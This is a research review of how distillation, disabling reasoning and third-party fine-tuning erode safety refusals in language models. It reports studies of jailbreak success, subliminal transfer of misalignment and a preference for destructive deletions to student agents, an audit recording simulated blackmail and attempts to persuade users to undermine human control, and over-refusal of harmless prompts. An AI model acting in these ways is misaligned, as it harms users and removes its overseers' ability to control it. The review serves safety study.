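Every student's rate of unsafe responses rose, by up to 16.6 points, even though the training data came from a model safer than any of them. In repeat runs with different random seeds, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, but Llama's was too small to distinguish from chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of a LoRA add-on gave nearly the same result (19.8%), so LoRA was not the cause.

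The researchers attribute much of the decline in safety to what they call boundary refusals, in which o1-mini stays within safe limits but engages with the subject. Examples include working through a multiple-choice question about safe and unsafe behaviour, discussing controversial history, or handling an unsafe role-play. A classifier model labelled 33.1% of the responses as boundary cases and 57.2% as simple refusals. Training on simple refusals alone left Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, and cut Gemma's increase from 16.6 points to 7.

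Boundary refusals, like weak vacillation, are acceptable individually, so a filter that judges responses one at a time will keep them. But the evidence against them is weaker, because removing them also shrank the training set by at least a third, and less training might itself do less damage. A student trained only on short refusals may also refuse more of everything, which wouldn't show up in a test made up of harmful prompts.

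A general loss of ability from the fine-tuning also contributed. All three students lost between 4 and 9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, whether or not the boundary refusals were included. Before training, Qwen3-8B produced irrelevant or unreadable text for 87% of the prompts in Swahili, which the training data did not include. After training it produced less of this and correspondingly more unsafe text, so some of its apparent safety had come from being unable to write Swahili.

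### Prompt templates

Distillation can also weaken refusals without passing on anything unsafe from the teacher. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small safety-trained models from larger ones in the same families, using 15,000 harmless instructions. The loss gave equal weight to matching the dataset's reference answers and matching the teacher's probabilities for each token.

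The researchers varied only the prompt template, which is the format of a model's input. A chat template surrounds each message with markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The other template presented the same words as plain text. The researchers tested every student in the chat format, which most people would use. For each student, the table shows the ASR on the benchmark where it lost the most safety.

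| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled in plain text | Distilled in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The internal measurements are consistent with this. Budathoki and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each student, like the one Arditi and colleagues found in chat models. The cosine similarity between each student's direction and the original was at least 0.97 after plain-text distillation, but only 0.53 to 0.75 after chat-format distillation.

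They suggest that developers distil in plain text and deploy in the chat format. This may hide the damage more than prevent it, since anyone who runs downloaded weights can choose the format. When the researchers also ran SORRY-Bench in plain text, they found that distilling in plain text had raised the ASR from 35.2% to 50.6% for Llama, from 19.9% to 41.0% for Gemma and from 44.9% to 57.7% for Qwen. The students distilled in the chat format also lost more safety on this benchmark in plain text than in the chat format, so testing only in the chat format can understate the damage from either kind of distillation.

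Most of this loss does not look inherited. Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the students on the reference answers alone, with no teacher. In the chat format, Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench was then 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench was 31.9%, both slightly higher than with a teacher. Llama's HarmBench ASR, however, was 22.5% without the teacher and 39.8% with it.

### Subliminal learning

The clearest evidence that a teacher's habits can pass to a student comes from experiments whose training data are unrelated to the habit. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, in which a teacher is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune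 a student on the rest without the instruction about cats. The student then says "cat" much more often when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect extends beyond animals to misalignment. After training on numbers, code or reasoning traces from a misaligned teacher, students also gave harmful or hostile responses to ordinary questions. The teacher and student usually started from the same model, which should make this transfer easier for mathematical reasons.

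Suppose both models start from the same weights, and earlier training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. One step of training to reduce the squared difference, with a small step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

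$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\big) = \eta \, \| J\Delta \|^2 \geq 0$$

The result can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or, at worst, at right angles to that direction. Since $\Delta$ contains everything the teacher learned, the student may acquire other things the teacher learned along with the numbers. The argument doesn't show how much it acquires, and it fails if the models start from different weights, because the same $J$ no longer describes both.

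### A hidden preference for deleting things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a teacher could pass a dangerous habit, rather than a harmless preference such as a fondness for cats, to a student agent. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, until it chose to delete in most cases. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. They removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns for words like "delete", "purge" and "wipe", then trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining plans.

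The student was given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action such as archiving. Its first action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Part of that increase comes from the teacher's style rather than its preference. The teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long, compared with 65 for the original model's, and went straight to a single action. A student that copies this style acts without investigating first, and will sometimes choose deletion for that reason alone. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained a second teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced every destructive tool with its reversible counterpart. This teacher's student chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time. The style therefore accounts for about 6 percentage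 points of the increase, and the preference accounts for the other 29 or so.

Those 29 points are an average over very different results. The researchers ran the whole procedure with three training seeds, the random numbers that set details such as the order of the data, and the students' rates were 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The standard error of the average is therefore about 15 points. The experiment is good evidence that the preference transfers, but it gives only a rough idea of how strongly.

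A second test let the agents investigate before acting and ran their actions in a simulated system. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the format-matched student. The student's default behavior had changed, but students nearly always obeyed instructions that explicitly forbade destruction, with destruction rates of 0% to 3% in almost every condition.

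More filtering did not help. A language model checked the filtered plans for any hint of destruction and removed only one of 1,200, and students trained on the rest still chose destruction first 41.8% of the time. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself might pass on the preference, because the teacher's preference affects which tasks have plans left after filtering. Students tended to be more destructive when the filter removed more plans. It kept 64, 245 and 127 plans for the three seeds, in the same order as the rates above. But a strongly biased teacher would lose more plans to the filter and also pass on more of its bias, and in larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters the preference transferred even though the filter removed little.

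The result across model families is much weaker. With Llama as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, the destructive rate rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5% across three seeds (35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%). One student therefore became less destructive than the model it started from. Copying the style could explain most of the 9-point rise, and there was no format-matched control for Qwen to rule this out. The same pair showed a larger effect in an earlier, smaller test with 20 shell tasks, where the student's use of one permission command as its first choice rose from 0% to 45%. That preference is not dangerous in itself, but it suggests that some habits pass between model families.

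### Covert distillation of closed models

Companies that keep their models' weights private still sell access to the models' text, which others can collect as training data. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this covertly with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It described the result as a danger to national security. It first stated that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", but two sentences later made the weaker claim that they are "unlikely to retain" those safeguards.

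Anthropic's evidence is about data collection. It attributed the accounts to the three companies using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms, and it described the content of the prompts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, mostly on coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic reported no safety tests of any model trained on this material, so both versions of the claim are inferences.

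The weaker version is reasonable, because part of Claude's protection comes from classifiers that run outside the model, and a student can't copy those by imitating Claude. A dataset about coding also contains few refusals, and R1's responses gave students little protection against attacks even when researchers had selected the responses for safety. The stronger version doesn't follow, because a student's refusals also depend on its starting model and on any safety training its developer adds. DeepSeek's own students refused most of the risky questions in a Chinese test, although five of the six started from models with no safety training.

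Later tests of Moonshot's models are consistent with the claim but can't confirm it. The British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training that model on output from Anthropic's Fable. Even if the accusation is true, nobody outside Moonshot knows how the model would have behaved without that output. A later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, does have safeguards. It refused nearly all of FAR.AI's direct requests for help with serious harm, but its safeguards failed under attack.

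The Decoder also suggests that distillation may have limited what Kimi K3 can do. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's responses would contain little on the subject. That might explain why Kimi K3 did worse on those tasks than its general ability would suggest. If the outlet's inference is right, safeguards on the teacher can affect the student's capabilities as well as its refusals. To settle the safety question, someone would have to train two copies of the same base model on similar data, one with Claude's responses and one without, and compare their refusals.

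### What decides how much transfers

The data, the form of distillation, and whether teacher and student share a base model seem to matter most. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the data and the form of distillation but kept the base model the same. They made teachers by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad medical or sports advice, or bad critiques. The students started as the original model and trained on harmless prompts. The researchers then measured how often the students gave coherent but unsafe, false or unhelpful answers. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

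| Form of distillation | Prompts on many everyday topics | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on that text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy: the teacher scores the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Training on mathematics prompts transferred much less of the bad behaviour than training on everyday prompts, even with more than six times as many examples, but it still raised the rate of bad behaviour roughly fourfold. With the everyday prompts, both methods that use the teacher's probabilities transferred more of the behaviour than imitating the teacher's text did. In the on-policy version, the student trained on its own text and never saw the teacher's. Removing misaligned responses from the student's text made no difference.

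The teacher's probabilities can outweigh the content of the text. When Askin and colleagues had a misaligned teacher score correct solutions from the mathematics dataset, its students still gave bad answers 21.8% of the time. In another experiment with Qwen3-14B, they paired each of two misaligned teachers with its own text and with the other's. Students of the teacher with bad medical tutoring gave bad answers about 52% of the time on average, whichever text they trained on, and students of the one with bad sports summaries did so 13% to 16% of the time. A student that only imitates text gets nothing else from its teacher, which may be why R1's way of writing a refusal made such a difference.

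Distillation from an aligned teacher can also restore safe behavior. Askin and colleagues made student models misaligned, then trained them with an aligned teacher. All three forms of distillation brought the rate of bad answers close to what it was before the misalignment. The students had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them, which probably made the recovery easier.

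Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a student can inherit a teacher's preference without sharing its base model, but that sharing one can greatly increase the transfer. Using Pythia, a family of small open models, they trained students on number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were pretrained on the data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

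The advantage of sharing a base model largely disappeared when the teacher scored the student's text and supplied its full probabilities. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from another model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base. The tests mostly used very small models and trivial preferences, so the figures may not carry over to refusals in large models.

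Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared only at certain sizes of LoRA add-on, vanished when they trained all the weights, and did not occur in Llama 3.1 at all. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect in a Pythia model while training all its weights. Dang and colleagues found transfer in Llama 3.1, though they used LoRA throughout and studied a different kind of habit.

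When a company trains its own base model on text from a rival's closed model, the two models don't share a base, and the company doesn't have the rival model's full output probabilities. Hidden habits should pass least easily under these conditions, so the student's safety probably depends mainly on what the text contains and on the company's own training. A developer that distils its own large model into a smaller one has those probabilities and can use on-policy distillation, which can pass on the teacher's faults even when the training text shows no trace of them. This method can also pass on safety. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, found that safety learned during pretraining passed to other models better through on-policy distillation than through the teacher's own text.

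## What happens when the reasoning is switched off or removed?

Distillation changes what a model writes in its reasoning trace, where it usually decides whether to refuse. People can also stop the model from writing a trace, mostly to get faster and cheaper answers.

"Removing the reasoning" can mean three things. A user can run a model with its thinking disabled or cut short. A developer can delete the reasoning traces from the safety training examples, while the model continues to reason about everything else. Or someone can train the model until it no longer reasons. Only the first leaves the weights unchanged, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

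### Skipping, shortening and lengthening the trace

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the six models DeepSeek distilled from R1, both with their normal reasoning and with three modifications. ZeroThink gives the model an empty trace, so it goes straight to the answer. LessThink gives it a one-sentence trace stating that it can answer without much thought. MoreThink keeps the model reasoning until it has tried to stop ten times or written 10,000 tokens. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the responses. In an earlier check, it had agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

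The table gives the share of safe responses, first on 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and then on 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak.

| R1 student | Normal | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.2% / 48.8% | 95.2% / 92.8% | 71.2% / 68.4% | 31.0% / 61.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 36.4% / 49.6% | 99.7% / 89.2% | 94.2% / 64.0% | 42.2% / 52.0% |
| Llama 8B | 46.6% / 48.8% | 99.7% / 96.8% | 98.1% / 70.8% | 61.3% / 52.0% |
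| Qwen 14B | 42.8% / 54.8% | 99.7% / 97.6% | 99.4% / 81.2% | 73.2% / 57.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 50.5% / 57.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 92.4% | 76.4% / 58.8% |
| Llama 70B | 55.3% / 67.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 94.8% | 86.9% / 73.6% |

With an empty trace, five of the six models gave a safe response to all but one of the StrongREJECT requests. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong instinct for safety, which their reasoning overrides. That is surprising, because five of the six started from models with no safety training. The scores count refusals as safe, but also vague or irrelevant answers, which models that learned to answer after a long trace might give more often when the trace is empty.

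Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because a ZeroThink response has no trace for the judge to flag. Jiang and colleagues also judged traces and answers separately, pooling the six students and R1. On StrongREJECT, both parts were safe in 41.1% of responses, and only the answer was safe in another 22.4%. In total, 63.5% of answers were safe, compared with an average of 99% under ZeroThink, so counting traces explains roughly two fifths of the gap. On WildJailbreak, 57.1% of answers were safe with a trace and 95.7% under ZeroThink, so counting traces explains less than a fifth. These shares are approximate because R1 has no ZeroThink score, but most of the improvement is in the answers themselves.

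MoreThink, which forces models to write more, also reduced the share of unsafe responses from every model, even though unsafe responses in the same study tended to be longer than safe ones. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always add risk. Jiang and colleagues think the extra length gives a model time to reconsider. The benefit was large for the bigger models on plain requests and small on jailbreaks.

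People who run a model themselves can also ask again after a refusal. On a 60-request subset of StrongREJECT, the 70B student gave safe responses 60% of the time, but only 33.3% of the requests got safe responses in all five samples. With ZeroThink, all five responses were safe for every request.

Reasoning models do much worse on reasoning tasks when they skip the trace. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, falls from 63% with thinking on to 24% with it off. Its average output falls from 11,394 tokens to 4,062, which is still long for an answer to one problem. The model evidently does some of its reasoning in the answer when it has no trace, so turning thinking off removes the separate trace but not all of the reasoning.

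### Qwen3 and GLM with thinking on and off

Qwen3-8B is a hybrid model, trained to work both with and without a reasoning trace. Hybrids are therefore better subjects for this question than the R1 students, which were not trained to start from an empty trace. Li and colleagues gave detailed SORRY-Bench results for four hybrids in both modes. They counted unsafe traces as well as unsafe answers, and listed the two separately in their table.

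| Model | Unsafe, thinking off | Change in unsafe answers | Added by unsafe traces before safe answers | Unsafe, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79% | +2.69 | +4.15 | 15.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03% | +6.27 | +8.58 | 21.88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47% | +2.78 | +6.18 | 15.43% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92% | −5.80 | +3.19 | 12.31% |

On average, turning thinking on raised the unsafe rate by 7.0 points, but 5.5 of those points came from unsafe reasoning traces followed by a safe answer. The rate of unsafe answers rose by 1.5 points on average, though the effect varied by model. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers nearly twice as often, while GLM-4.5-Air gave them about 40% less often.

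Other researchers who judge the answers alone also find that Qwen3 gives harmful ones more often with thinking on. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* used 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts, and turning thinking on raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14B, and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32B. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that jailbreaks almost always succeeded more often in thinking mode.

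*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sent 1,128 harmful requests to Qwen3 models of different sizes and graded how risky and how usable each answer was. Thinking made the mid-sized models safer and more likely to refuse, but it made the smallest (0.6B) and largest (235B) riskier. The paper attributes the largest model's result to a tendency to help with everything, even treating a malicious goal as a reasonable premise.

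These results are less contradictory than they look. The jailbreaks in WildJailbreak give a model material it can use to reason its way into complying, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly used harmful questions from existing benchmarks. Li and colleagues also found thinking less safe on plain requests, but their scoring rule counts unsafe reasoning traces. Thinking quite possibly helps a mid-sized Qwen3 model answer a plain harmful request safely while making the same model easier to jailbreak. Testing this would require running both kinds of prompt with thinking on and off, and scoring only the answers.

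### Deliberative alignment

Safety training can teach a model to refuse immediately or to reason its way to a refusal. This difference may explain why reasoning makes some models safer and others less safe. In most safety training, the developer's written policy only guides whoever labels or grades the examples, so the model never reads it and has to infer the rules from the examples.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching a model its safety policy directly. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gives the model safety-related prompts along with the relevant part of the policy, and the model writes reasoning traces and answers that refer to it. A grader that is also given the policy filters the results. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the filtered examples, so the model learns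 to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, it uses RL, with a grader that has access to the policy, to improve the model's reasoning about the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded message asking how to take payments for an adult website without the police being able to trace them, and tells the model not to show the decoded text. In its trace, o1 decodes the message and writes that the website may be legal but that avoiding the police suggests otherwise. It then goes through the policy, identifies the user's attempt to trick it, and refuses. A model that had to refuse in its opening words could not decode the request first.

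OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless prompts. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* independently found that training on refusals alone teaches superficial shortcuts, and that training a model to reason about each request generalizes better to unfamiliar attacks.

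If a model recalls its safety policy in its reasoning trace, removing the trace should remove some of its protection. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are an obvious test case, because the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that they learned to refuse through deliberative alignment.

### The gpt-oss models under attack

With thinking off and no added attack, gpt-oss-120b still refused almost every prompt in three of Li and colleagues' five datasets. The effect of turning thinking off appeared under their strongest attack, which interferes with the beginning of the model's response. On AdvBench, this attack succeeded on 35.2% of prompts (183 of 520) with thinking off and on none with thinking on.

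Without a reasoning trace, gpt-oss-120b can still refuse a plain request, but it seems to lose the ability to recover once something has pushed it towards a harmful answer. With reasoning on, the gpt-oss models often identified the problem in their trace and then moved away from the harmful answer.

Some of the 35.2% may arise because the models are easier to attack in a format they never saw in training. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning levels but no setting that turns reasoning off, so Li and colleagues had to force the models to skip it. The model still refused nearly all plain harmful requests in the same format, which suggests that the unfamiliar format isn't the whole explanation.

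Reasoning can also undo the protection it provides. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that a Llama model commits early to refusing, while gpt-oss-20b can switch between refusing and complying during its reasoning trace. The reasoning produced a refusal in all 7 cases tested and reversed one in 6 of 10. These samples are too small to give meaningful rates, but they show that both changes can happen.

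Deliberative alignment can't be the only reason that thinking sometimes helps. Seed-OSS-36B and GLM-4.5-Air also resisted jailbreaks better with thinking on, while openPangu and most of the Qwen3 models did worse. The strongest attack raised the average ASR by 41.4 points with thinking off and by 34.6 with it on. Thinking tended to weaken this attack even for models that were less safe with thinking on under normal conditions. Any reasoning trace gives a model some room to recover from a bad start, whether or not it learned to consult a policy there. A jailbreak in the user's prompt works differently because the misleading story stays in the model's context throughout its reasoning.

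Both gpt-oss models were among Li and colleagues' three safest, even with unsafe traces counted. One might expect counting traces to hurt these models, because OpenAI put no direct pressure on what their traces contain. It wants traces to remain useful for detecting misbehaviour, and warns that they may include language its policies don't allow. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the filter in the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment as removing examples with unsafe answers.

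### An audit that changed three things at once

Li and colleagues ran the same weights on the same machines in both modes. Comparisons between a company's service and a downloaded copy are often less careful. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot AI's model in two setups.

| | Moonshot's own service | Official weights on another host |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | On | Off |
| Moonshot's filter | Active | Absent |
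| Blackmail in a simulated scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Honesty score | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 70% | 4% |

The host and the filter changed along with the reasoning setting, so the audit doesn't establish that Kimi K3 becomes far more dangerous when it stops reasoning, although it lists the changes in blackmail and honesty as effects of that setting. The filter clearly had a large effect of its own, since it returned empty responses to most of the harmless prompts, and an empty response in a blackmail test would contain no blackmail.

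The audit covers only two of the four combinations of reasoning on or off and filtering on or off. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware could test a third by running the model unfiltered with reasoning on. If the blackmail rate stayed near 25%, the filter would explain the gap, and if it fell to 4%, the reasoning would.

Other reasons for caution are that the audit has a single author and an empty limitations section, and that the refusal rates in its appendix don't match those in the main text. Agarwal warns against relying on a figure from any one setup. The table is good evidence for that warning, but not for any claim about what reasoning does to safety.

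### Safety training without traces

A developer who wants a reasoning model to refuse more often can train it either on example refusals that include a reasoning trace working out why the request is harmful, or on examples that contain only the refusal. Answer-only examples are cheaper to produce, and large collections already exist from the training of ordinary chat models.

Jiang and colleagues compared safety training with and without reasoning traces on the 7B and 8B models distilled from R1, using the same 40,000 instructions. In one version, GPT-3.5 wrote safe answers with no reasoning. In the other, DeepSeek's 70B distilled model wrote traces and answers, and the researchers kept an instruction only if Llama Guard classified all five sampled responses as safe.

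| Student and training | Safe, StrongREJECT | Safe, WildJailbreak | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| 7B, answers only | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| 7B, traces and answers | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| 8B, before | 46.6% | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| 8B, answers only | 98.1% | 97.2% | 17.4% |
| 8B, traces and answers | 62.3% | 62.8% | 40.5% |

Training on answers alone made the models far safer but cut their scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by more than half. However, the teachers also differed. GPT-3.5 was heavily moderated, while the 70B student gave safe responses to only 55.3% of the StrongREJECT requests, so its traces may have been poor training data even after filtering. The answers-only scores are also close to the same students' scores with an empty trace. Training on 40,000 answers without traces may have taught the students to skip the trace,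 which would explain both the added safety and the lower programming scores.

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher the same. They had each model write its own safety examples after telling it that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They then fine-tuned the model on the examples that a classifier accepted, and repeated the training after deleting the reasoning traces from the refusals but not from the responses to harmless prompts. Their safety score averages the harmful-response rates on three tests and the over-refusal rate on a fourth, so lower is better.

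| Model | Before | Refusals with traces | Refusals without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.7% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.1% | 19.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% | 29.6% | 27.0% |

Without traces, the 7B student was no safer than when it started, and the 8B student kept only about a quarter of its safety improvement. The 8B student's average score on reasoning tests also fell, from 67.6% to 64.1%. Lee and colleagues suspect that switching between thinking on harmless prompts and not thinking on harmful ones disrupts the model's reasoning, but they note that the experiment doesn't test this. The tiny Qwen3 model did slightly better on safety without traces, but its reasoning also got worse.

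The combined score doesn't show whether the models trained without traces complied with more harmful requests or refused more harmless ones. Results from another method in the same study suggest that over-refusal could account for most of the difference. DirectRefusal trains a model on refusals preceded by a fixed trace that contains no reasoning about the request. It cut the 8B student's harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 54.0% to 0.6%, but raised its refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts from 0.4% to 50.0%. Over-refusal makes up a quarter of the combined score, so if the 8B student trained without traces refused as many harmless prompts as the DirectRefusal one, that would account for about 12 of the 14.6 points separating it from the student trained with traces.

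The two studies may agree, because refusals without reasoning can teach a model to refuse a great deal, and Jiang and colleagues' two safety tests contain only harmful prompts, so they would measure only the benefit. The effect isn't reliable, however. In Zhang, Loye and colleagues' study, empty traces and stock apologies made Qwen3-14B much safer but didn't make the 7B student any safer.

Ordinary chat models show a similar pattern. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on about a thousand safety examples containing a refusal statement, an explanation of why the request is harmful, or both. All three complied with at most 3% of harmful requests, but the version trained only on explanations answered 71% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 24% for statements alone and 36% for both. Because the explanations were part of the answer rather than a separate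 reasoning trace, the result applies to reasoning models only by analogy. It suggests that models easily learn a stock refusal and easily overuse it, and that explanations help them tell which requests to refuse.

### gpt-oss-20b-base

In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, a version of the smaller model. Morris had trained it to behave like a base model again. Morris said the result had "basically reversed the alignment part" of its training, and wrote that the model no longer produces a chain of thought and only predicts the next token of ordinary text (VentureBeat, 2025).

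The new model gives instructions that the original refuses to give, including instructions for illegal activities. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. These tests were short and informal, and Morris published no refusal rate for either model, so there is no way to calculate the share of safe responses the new model kept.

Some of the earlier training survived. When the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant, the model sometimes still behaves like a polite chatbot, and in the original gpt-oss chat format it can still do reasoning tasks, though less well. Morris claims only to have approximated how OpenAI's original base model would continue a text, not to have recovered its weights.

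The training Morris used to make gpt-oss-20b-base removed the reasoning, the habit of answering as an assistant and the refusals together, and a base model wouldn't refuse even if it could reason. The model therefore doesn't prove that removing reasoning removes safety, although people have taken it as proof. Li and colleagues' results are evidence against that claim for plain requests, because the larger gpt-oss model still refused them with its reasoning off and its weights unchanged. A fairer test would send the same harmful requests, in the same chat format, to the original model with its reasoning on, to the original with its reasoning off, and to Morris's version. If the original refused with its reasoning off and Morris's version complied, the missing reasoning couldn't explain the difference.

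## What does ordinary fine-tuning by third parties do to safety?

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model want it to do a particular job, such as answering medical questions or writing in a company's style. Reasoning training is a special case in which the job is solving hard problems step by step. Researchers knew well before open reasoning models existed that other kinds of harmless training could weaken refusals.

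### Early results on chat models

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets of everyday requests and helpful answers. They made one pass over each dataset and used the official settings for Llama. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the table counts only responses that scored 5.

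| Model and dataset | Harmful before | Harmful after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 80% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 84% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 88% |
| Llama-2, LLaVA-Instruct (images) | 0% | 18.8% | 81% |

Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a developer who tested only other subjects could miss much of the loss of safety.

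The damage also depended on the training settings. Models generally became more harmful with a higher learning rate, which moves the weights further at each step, and with smaller batches, which average each step over fewer examples. Extra passes over the data did not always have this effect, probably because overtrained models also got worse at answering harmful requests.

### Full training and LoRA

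In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer chat models on the same 330 requests and found far larger safety losses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either updating every weight or training a LoRA add-on. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

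| Model and method | ASR before | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

The results for full training are dramatic but not very realistic. Guo and colleagues made five passes over the data with small batches and a learning rate 2.5 times that of the 2023 Llama experiments. After training on 5,000 examples, the Llama model did little better than guessing on MMLU, so a developer who checked it would discard it.

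The LoRA result for Llama is more worrying. The model kept only 59% of its safe responses but nearly all its general knowledge, so a developer might well release it. Qwen kept 98% of its safe responses after the same fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned Llama model kept its refusal signal. Guo and colleagues decoded its hidden states layer by layer and found that the tendency to begin with a refusal still grew through the network, but the tendency to comply grew earlier and ended up stronger. They also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final state almost completely determines the next word, whatever caused the change.

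### Which harmless data do the most damage

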